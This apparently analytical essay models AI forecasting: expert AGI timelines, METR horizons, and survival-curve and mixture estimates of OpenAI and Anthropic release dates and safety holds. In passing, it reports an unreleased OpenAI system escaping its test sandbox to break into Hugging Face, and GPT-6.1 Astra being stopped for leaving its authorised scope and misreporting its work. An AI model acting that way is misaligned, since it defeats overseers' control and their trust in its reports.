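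| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 or 2058 if probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians across the panel, not one person's answers. Quoting 2050 without its condition therefore makes the experts sound seven or eight years more optimistic than they were.

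Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, roughly half the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. An interval that shows only a typical member's uncertainty would leave out the disagreement, making it about 30% too narrow if variation here means statistical variance.

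The answer to the AGI question depends on developers' decisions, unlike the answers to the AI Impacts task questions. If a company kept a qualifying system internal, as many researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected, the system would not be commercially available. The 2050 date therefore depends on capability, price and release, and the answers don't separate them.

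The date also depends on what panel members will recognise as AGI. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2045 might think the rest of the panel won't agree until 2050. Readers objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had misreported an earlier question of this kind, which asked members to predict the panel's opinion, and the Institute revised the report.

Forecasts differ greatly when AGI is defined more loosely. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll's definition required only a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. The poll was small, but a difference this large is probably due more to the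 definition than to the sample.

The Institute also asked for forecasts of METR's time horizons. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth that members expected by December had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening.

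The panel's starting point was out of date when the survey opened, because Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview but METR hadn't yet published a measurement of it. A forecaster who treated 1.5 hours as the true frontier was about one doubling behind.

The experts' forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is a doubling about every seven months. The median expert then expected an 8-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, which is 1.2 doublings after 3.4 hours. Even if that happened on January 1, each doubling would take about 29 months. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. A slowdown is possible, but the one implied by the experts' forecasts is far more severe than any in the measured trend.

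### The record on resolved questions

The Institute's earlier tournament gives a longer test. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to answer 172 questions, mostly about catastrophic risks. Hadshar describes four stages of deliberation over four months, with incentives for both accurate predictions and persuasive reasons.

One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. The experts did better, but the two groups' Brier scores, 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, were both much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Both groups badly underestimated progress, although a single miss doesn't prove that they were poorly calibrated.

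A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus covers more questions, 111 in all, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned it in 2019 and offered prizes. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the crowd's final forecasts on them.

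Prieto checked where each true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, results should be spread evenly from the bottom of its distributions to the top. Across all 69 questions he found no evidence of bias, but this hid errors in opposite directions:

| Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Underestimated progress |
| Computing power | Overestimated |
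| Number of research papers | Overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

When the crowd overestimated, it often did so by a lot, with the true value more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. Prieto doubts that all these measures are very informative about AI, since the supercomputer rankings in the computing questions mostly cover machines that run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may reflect conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

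The crowd was only modestly accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range of possible answers gets zero. The average was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of forecasts scored no better than the even spread. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasting. In a smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions about AI, so AI questions are not always this hard.

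AI researchers have also been too optimistic about particular tasks. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15, even as their forecast for when machines would match humans at everything moved earlier.

The best evidence of underestimation therefore comes from benchmark scores and contests with clear right answers. A milestone defined by time horizon resembles these, so the panel's 2030 date for 8-hour tasks may be too late. There is less reason to move its AGI date earlier, because that milestone also requires a commercial release, an affordable price and agreement among the panel, and none of these tournaments tested forecasts of all three.

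### Does short-range accuracy carry over to distant dates?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on a benchmark of general questions, better than every AI model tested. Typical questions are whether a swimming record will still stand a month later, or whether a country will have more riots over a set 30-day period than its recent average. If good judgement is a general skill, the superforecasters' date of 2047 deserves more trust than a date from people without such a forecasting record.

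Prieto's analysis gives this some support. In the Metaculus tournament, scores did not fall as the time between a question's closing and its resolution grew. But he compared waits of under a year with waits of about two years, whereas 2047 was 21 years away when the panel answered. His estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the change in score of −0.002 to +0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, which fits the interval's width, that range includes a loss of about 0.7 points a year, enough to eliminate the crowd's average advantage over the even spread.

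There is also a reason to expect forecasts to be less accurate further ahead. Most of the decisions that shape the next few months have already been made or can change only so much, while outcomes two decades away depend on budgets, laws and release policies that nobody has yet considered. Superforecasters can't have learned from practice on such long-range questions, because almost none have resolved. Even three years ahead, their general skill did not help them beat the experts on the mathematical olympiad.

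The AI Impacts FAQ answers a broader version of this objection by arguing that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. It also calls the survey's forecasts "rough estimates" and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. The FAQ's argument is a good reason to consult a panel when there is nothing better, but it doesn't show that the panel's dates are accurate.

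Short-range questions are more useful for finding mistakes. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2050 because they think AI progress will soon slow down should also predict modest benchmark results next year. If AI systems repeatedly reach the predicted scores early, we would have reason to doubt the forecaster's reasoning long before 2050. Accurate short-range forecasts would be weaker evidence for that reasoning, since two people can agree about next year's time horizons and still disagree by decades about when a company will sell a system that meets the Institute's definition.

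## Estimating a release date from past intervals and lags

Expert panels mostly date events that are years away. For a developer's next model, which may be only weeks away, a forecaster can start from the developer's own past release dates. OpenAI made eight leading releases between August 2025 and November 2026:

| Model | Release date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
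| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The mean interval is 67 days and the median is 56. The list leaves out cheaper models and GPT-5.1, an update that added a choice of personalities.

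Two of the dates depend on whose access counts. OpenAI opened GPT‑5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The 9 July date comes from a notice on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business and personal subscribers got it a day later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*, so counting only general access would change that date to 4 September. Bloomberg (2026) and the version-tracking site endoflife.date agree on the date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

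### From intervals to a probability

A survival curve shows, for each day, the chance that an event has not happened yet. The hazard rate is the chance that the event will happen in the next short period if it hasn't already. When the hazard rate is high, the curve falls quickly.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. It then equals 1 divided by the mean interval, or about 1.5% a day, and the chance of still waiting after t days is e^(−t/66.7). The chance that OpenAI releases a successor within 60 days of 17 November, which means by 16 January 2027, is:

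1 − e^(−60/66.7) = 59%

Four of the seven intervals (57%) lasted 60 days or less, so counting them gives nearly the same answer as the constant hazard. This agreement is partly luck, because two of the intervals were 56 days. With a cutoff of 55 days, the count would have given 29% and the constant hazard 56%.

A constant hazard is also implausible in the first few weeks. It gives a 10% chance of a new leading model within a week of the last one, yet the shortest interval in the list is 28 days. If the hazard really were constant at 1.5% a day, seven intervals in a row would all last at least 28 days only about one time in 20. (The rule for choosing releases may explain some of this, since it leaves out smaller updates that came soon after a big one.)

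Developers need time to train and test a model, so the hazard probably rises with the wait. A common way to model this is the Weibull curve, where the chance of no release by day t is e^(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard is constant when k is 1 and grows in proportion to the time waited when k is 2. With k at 2 and the same mean interval, λ is 75.3 days and the hazard is about 0.35% a day on day 10 and 2.1% a day on day 60.

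| Days after 17 November | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (k = 2) | Past intervals this short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 15% | 1 of 7 |
| 60 | 59% | 47% | 4 of 7 |
| 90 | 74% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| 120 | 83% | 92% | 6 of 7 |

The median date is 2 January under the constant hazard and 19 January under the rising one. A k of about 2.5 fits the seven intervals best and lowers the 60-day chance to 43%.

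The small sample matters more than the shape of the curve. If the hazard is constant, a 95% confidence interval for the mean wait runs from 36 to 166 days, so the chance of a release within 60 days could be from 30% to 81%. The 60 days after 17 November also include Christmas and New Year, but only one of the seven past intervals did.

### How the counting rule changes the answer

| Change to the list | Mean | Median | Constant hazard, 60 days | Raw intervals, 60 days |
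|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 56 | 59% | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Add GPT-5.1 (12 November 2025) | 58 | 56 | 64% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Date GPT-5.6 from its preview | 67 | 64 | 59% | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Leave out GPT-5.3-Codex | 78 | 76 | 54% | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Add GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September 2026) | 58 | 52.5 | 64% | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Dating GPT-5.6 from its preview does not change the constant-hazard forecast, because the mean interval depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases between them. It does change the raw count, because the wait between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra rises from 56 days to 69, which is over the 60-day threshold.

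Each of these changes is defensible. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised coding model. GPT-6.1 Sol was a cheaper model, but OpenAI's release notes describe its performance on complex tasks as close to Astra's. If any new OpenAI model counts, the question is almost pointless because the answer is nearly certain. The endoflife.date table lists releases on six separate days between 29 September and 19 November 2026, about one every ten days, and at that rate the chance of another within 60 days is above 99%. A forecaster should therefore read the resolution criteria before choosing which past releases to count.

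### Why the intervals are not independent

These calculations treat the intervals as independent, but a delay to one release lengthens the interval before it and shortens the one after it. OpenAI says it limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the US government's request. If it had opened the model to everyone on 26 June, the intervals before and after the release would have been 64 and 69 days instead of 77 and 56.

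OpenAI also tends to release models on particular weekdays. The first seven releases were all on Thursdays, so the first six intervals are exact multiples of seven days. GPT-6.2 Astra broke the pattern with a Tuesday release. A smooth survival curve ignores weekdays and spreads probability over weekends and holidays, when a launch is unlikely. This matters little for a 60-day forecast but a lot for a three-day one.

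A more serious problem is that rivals' launches can change a developer's schedule. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that insiders described an urgent push at OpenAI in early December to speed up development in response, and that chief executive Sam Altman paused non-core projects and moved teams to work on models. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, an interval that reflects Google's schedule as well as OpenAI's.

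A forecaster can include the effect of a rival's launch in the hazard. Suppose a rival's launch doubles OpenAI's hazard for two weeks. If that launch comes early in the 60-day window, the constant-hazard forecast rises from 59% to 67%. The forecaster then needs to predict the rival's launch too, which depends on hidden decisions at another company.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The shared date is weak evidence of rivalry on its own, because it could be a coincidence. If Anthropic launched a leading model at random about once every 60 days, there would be a 13% chance that at least one of OpenAI's eight release dates matched an Anthropic launch. If both companies launched only on Thursdays, the chance of a match on at least one of OpenAI's seven Thursday dates would be 58%.

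### Preemption games

In economics, a preemption game is a race in which each side gains by moving first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. The first to adopt takes profit from the other, and each firm can see the other's move and respond.

In a simplified version for model releases, two developers each have a model that gains one point of value for each week of work, up to ten points in week 10. The first to release also gets a four-point bonus from attention and new customers, which they split if they release together. The developer that releases second finishes its work and releases in week 10, for ten points.

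If both plan to release in week 10, each expects 12 points. Releasing in week 9 instead would give 9 + 4 = 13, so each is tempted to release a week early. The other can then do better by releasing in week 8, and so on. This stops at week 6, where going first gives 6 + 4 = 10, the same as going second. The first release therefore comes four weeks early, and the four points lost by releasing early cancel the four gained by being first.

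Now suppose the bonus is only one point, perhaps because a rival with a finished model can respond within days. Going first in week 9 gives 9 + 1 = 10, less than the 10.5 each would get by releasing together in week 10, so both wait and release in the same week.

Rivalry can produce either an early release followed by a gap or a cluster of releases. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from going first is large, one firm adopts early and the other follows later, but when it is smaller, the firms may also wait and adopt together. A cluster also forms if one developer launches when the other has a finished model waiting, because the second has little reason to delay. This is the most plausible way for rivalry to explain the 5 February releases, since a company cannot build a model in a day but can bring forward the launch of a finished one. AI developers also have to guess how close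 their rivals are, which the basic model leaves out, and a developer that wrongly expects a rival to launch may rush unnecessarily.

Clusters have other possible causes. Two developers that receive the same new chips at about the same time may finish training runs together without paying any attention to each other. Several kinds of evidence would help separate rivalry from coincidence:

- Internal messages or plans, dated before and after a rival's launch, that show a changed release date. The reported push before GPT-5.2 is the closest thing to this in OpenAI's record.
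- More launches in the two weeks after a rival's surprise launch than at other times, after allowing for favourite weekdays. A shared supply of chips would cause clusters without making one company reliably follow the other.
- Signs of haste, such as a shorter testing period than the developer normally allows.

The second test needs far more data than OpenAI's record contains. If a rival made eight launches over the same period, the two-week windows after them would cover up to 112 of the 467 days, and about 1.7 of OpenAI's seven later releases would be expected to fall in them by chance. Four or more would fall there about 6% of the time even if the rival's launches had no effect on OpenAI's timing.

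Rivalry can also affect capability milestones. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI said it pursued the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is better evidence of preemption than a coincidence of dates, because the company gave its rivals' progress as its reason.

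### Measuring the release lag

A long interval between releases can mean that training was slow or that the developer held back a finished model. For example, the last interval in OpenAI's list includes the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A forecaster needs the release lag to tell these cases apart, but developers disclose only parts of it.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of the capability inside the developer | First outside access | Lag |
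|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Test results announced 7 August 2026 | 3 September | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Manuscript dated 30 September 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 55 days |
| Claude version used on the Riemann hypothesis | Proof finished 16 November 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 8 days |

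Even the completed lags are probably too short, because a model can have an ability before anyone uses or tests it. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. The model's advance in hacking therefore happened no later than those evaluations. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training before the release, so the lag might have been shorter without the pause.

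The kind of access matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol took another 13 days to go from limited preview to general release.

In an earlier example, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Less than three weeks later it released GPT-5, which was a different model. A forecaster who judged OpenAI's capabilities by GPT-5 would have underestimated them.

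The unfinished lags need special treatment. Statisticians call them censored, which means that the true value is known only to be larger than the one recorded. Leaving them out biases the estimate towards models that came out quickly. The two completed lags average 35 days. Under a constant hazard, the correct estimate divides all the time spent waiting, including by unreleased models, by the number of releases:

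(42 + 27 + 55 + 8) ÷ 2 = 66 days

Two releases are far too few for a reliable figure, but including the censored cases nearly doubles the estimate. Even 66 days may be too low, because the method assumes that every model is eventually released. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's (2026) summary of the report, some of the companies' unreleased models may never reach the public, and staff had discussed keeping future frontier models internal. Neither company had adopted that as a general policy, but OpenAI confirmed that its new safety requirements might delay releases. Lags from early 2026 may therefore not predict those in 2027 well.

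### Milestones reached by internal models

The gap between capability and release is clearest in mathematics, because a developer can publish a proof without giving anyone access to the model that found it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. In late November, after GPT-6.2 Astra had come out, Business Today, summarising an Axios report, still described the model as unreleased.

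Some of these results have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Two of the most prominent manuscripts concern the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones at negative even integers. OpenAI's manuscripts make the weaker claim that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, or above 11/12 in the second version.

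kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that mathematician Alexander Dunn said in October he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. Neither manuscript had completed peer review by 29 October. OpenAI said that the zeta work departed from its standard procedure and that people edited the 11/12 manuscript for readability.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, which Alpöge says Claude compiled. He waited to publish until the day after Anthropic's stock began trading. By that timeline,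 the milestone came four days before the public heard of it, and nobody outside Anthropic could use the model.

Anthropic had given one earlier hint of the model's ability when it reported in August that an unreleased Claude had improved a result about how many of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the work, and a Lean version passed a standard validation tool. According to ETV Bharat, the company said then that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. A forecaster with access to the internal model in August would have had some reason to expect more progress, but could not have used it to predict a date in November.

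The checks on the November proof are much stronger than those on most of OpenAI's manuscripts. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. A computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, so two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Separate programs then checked the proof itself.

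Lean relies on a small program called a kernel to check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians.

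The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalised version. By December no journal had published a complete account that a person could follow, and Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the proof. The certificate also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says that Claude supplied the decisive step and "far outpaced" him near the end, but he chose the general approach, so a milestone that required an AI to prove the hypothesis without human direction would probably still be unmet.

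If the November proof is correct, the conclusions of both OpenAI zeta manuscripts are true, because zeros with a real part of 1/2 can't have a real part above 7/8. The manuscripts' own proofs could still be faulty, so whether OpenAI's internal model could do this mathematics in September still depends on the review of its arguments.

The Navier–Stokes claim is less settled. Many people consider it credible, according to ETV Bharat, but it has no formal recognition, and critics say that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. If the solution holds, an internal model first helped solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems in September, two months before the Riemann proof. A forecasting question tied to the prize award would resolve much later, because the institute's rules require publication and then at least two years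 of scrutiny.

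## How a hidden decision enters the forecast error

A forecaster can allow for decisions that nobody outside the developer can see by treating a release date as a sum:

release date = capability date + release lag

A pause in training moves the capability date, and a decision to keep back a finished model lengthens the lag. For each choice the developer might make, the forecaster writes a separate forecast and gives the choice a probability. The overall forecast is the weighted average of the separate ones, which statisticians call a mixture:

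P(release by day t) = sum over decisions of P(decision) × P(release by day t, given that decision)

### Ordinary and held releases

Suppose a model has just reached some capability and the forecaster knows the date. If the developer proceeds as usual, the lag averages 60 days with a standard deviation of 20. If it orders a hold, the lag averages 150 days with a standard deviation of 60. The forecaster puts the chance of a hold at 25%, so the mean lag is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 150 = 82.5 days.

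The variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

| Source of error | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter within each path | 0.75 × 20² + 0.25 × 60² | 1,200 |
| Not knowing which path applies | 0.75 × (60 − 82.5)² + 0.25 × (150 − 82.5)² | 1,519 |
| Total | | 2,719 |

Not knowing the decision alone accounts for 56% of the variance. This share understates the effect of a possible hold, because a held release is also harder to time than an ordinary one. If a hold were impossible, the variance would be 400 and the overall standard deviation would be 20 days instead of 52.

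With two paths, the part due to the decision equals p × (1 − p) × d², where p is the chance of a hold and d is the gap between the two averages. Because the gap is squared, the length of a possible hold matters a lot. Raising the chance of a hold from 25% to 35% increases this part from 1,519 to 1,843, while making the average hold a month longer instead increases it to 2,700.

Learning the decision can make the date less certain. A forecaster who hears that there will be no hold can cut the standard deviation from 52 days to 20, but one who hears that there will be a hold has to raise it to 60. Averaged over the two cases, the variance falls from 2,719 to 1,200, but only if the developer has already decided. If it hasn't, there is no decision to learn yet, and its own executives face much the same uncertainty as everyone else.

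The capability date is usually uncertain too. If its standard deviation is 30 days and it is uncorrelated with the lag, its variance of 900 brings the total variance to 3,619, a standard deviation of 60 days. But the two are probably correlated. A model that becomes good at hacking sooner than expected may alarm its developer into delaying release, so an early capability date goes with a long lag and is weaker evidence of an early release than it seems. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the total falls to 45 days.

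### Adding the chance of cancellation

If there is also a 10% chance that the developer cancels the release, with the other 90% divided between the ordinary and held paths as before, the forecast no longer has a usable mean. Counting "never" as 1,000 days gives an average of 174 days, and counting it as 10,000 gives 1,074. Leaving out the cancellations gives 82.5 days again, but that average covers only models that are released.

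The probability of release by a given day still works, because a cancelled model simply never adds to it. If the dates on each path follow a bell curve, the figures are:

| Days after the capability | Ordinary path | Held path | Mixture | Mixture with 10% cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 7% | 39% | 35% |
| 90 | 93% | 16% | 74% | 67% |
| 120 | Over 99% | 31% | 83% | 74% |
| 180 | Over 99% | 69% | 92% | 83% |

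The last column can never rise above 90%. Its median is 71 days, against 67 without the chance of cancellation.

The forecast also changes if day 90 passes with no release and no word from the developer. The chance that the model was on the ordinary path falls to 13%, the chance of a hold rises to 57%, and the chance of cancellation rises from 10% to 30%.

### The holds of 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system escaped from the isolated environment of an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover this, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted the work gradually. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended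 for release. OpenAI disclosed this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so anyone extrapolating its progress in early August probably didn't know about it.

GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, caused a second slowdown. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

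Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release date was unclear and could slip, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay. The framework required the slowdown, so anyone who had read it could have predicted how OpenAI would respond to a Critical result, but not when the result would come or how long the safeguards would take to build.

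Over the following days, outsiders learned more about whether Astra would come out than about when. On 10 August, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model, which made cancellation seem less likely. On 18 August, OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, with no end date. 杨 reported that executives gave no estimate of the delay and that Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was still far from back to normal.

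Sixteen days later, OpenAI released Astra. The company had restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model first, on 3 September. A forecaster who took the August statements as signs of a long hold would have predicted a release date far too late.

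Part of the confusion was about which model OpenAI meant, because the August post didn't say what the largest run was for. On 1 September OpenAI explained that the larger runs it had held back longest were for future versions of Astra. Stopping them therefore delayed the capabilities of later models but had little or no effect on Astra's release. OpenAI also addressed some of the danger by initially limiting advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. A forecasting question about when outsiders could use those abilities freely would therefore resolve later than one about Astra's release.

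The next hold came less than a month after the launch. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what kind of work it had done. At the start of that month OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and praised its tendency to stay within its authorised scope, so that model's good safety results were a poor guide to its successor.

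Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, while Exame and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. The decision was a cancellation for a forecasting question that named GPT-6.1 Astra, but a hold of at most 50 days for a question about the next Astra model.

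OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems in September. Bloomberg called the pause brief, but reported on 17 November that training had resumed only recently, after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access. That suggests the pause lasted more than a month. GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon after training resumed, so OpenAI had probably done most of its training before the pause. OpenAI also kept releasing other products, including the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

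### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and to improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training.

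Unlike Astra's hold, this one delays the capability itself, because no finished model is waiting. Release could be many months away. If every later step takes as long as planned, the release slips by the full delay. The slip could be smaller if the extra alignment work shortens later safety testing, or larger because Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller internal research projects are continuing, so the company's progress hasn't stopped.

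Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A forecaster should therefore expect an average delay of more than six weeks. If there is a 60% chance that Anthropic is satisfied in January, and the same chance after each further six-week extension, the average delay is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 weeks, with a 16% chance of 18 weeks or more.

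Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. If a new model speeds up research by 10% compared with the old one, a 14-day wait delays the next model by only about 1.3 days. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the next model by five to eight days on the same assumption. The delay would be longer if each new model sped up research by more.

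Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October reported a recent delay of "more than a month" to a new base model, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Investors who read the prospectus could have known about the delay five weeks before it made headlines.

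The same commentary argues that the delay did Anthropic little commercial harm, since the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. That may be true, but autumn releases are weak evidence of a training delay's effect, because the company had already trained the models behind them. The commentary also mentions a hold on general release of some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse.

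### How the year compares with the mixture

| Decision | Main effect | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Delayed general release | 13 days |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Moved capability dates | Two weeks |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | Moved capability dates of later Astra models | Ended 28 August; start unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra slowdown | Lengthened the release lag | 27 days from announcement to release |
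| GPT-6.1 Astra stopped | Cancelled that version | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Moved capability dates | Probably over a month |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Moves the next model's capability date | At least six weeks; unfinished |

The 27 days for Astra don't measure the delay, because OpenAI never published its original launch date. If it had planned to release the model on 27 August, the slowdown delayed the release by a week.

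Outsiders know of nine leading models that OpenAI released or was about to release between August 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI delayed, restricted or cancelled three of them (33%), and one of those three never came out (11% of the nine). These rates are close to the 25% and 10% in the example, but all three cases are among the last four models. A forecaster who expects 2027 to resemble late 2026 should therefore use a much higher chance of a hold. The count also leaves out any delays that outsiders didn't learn about.

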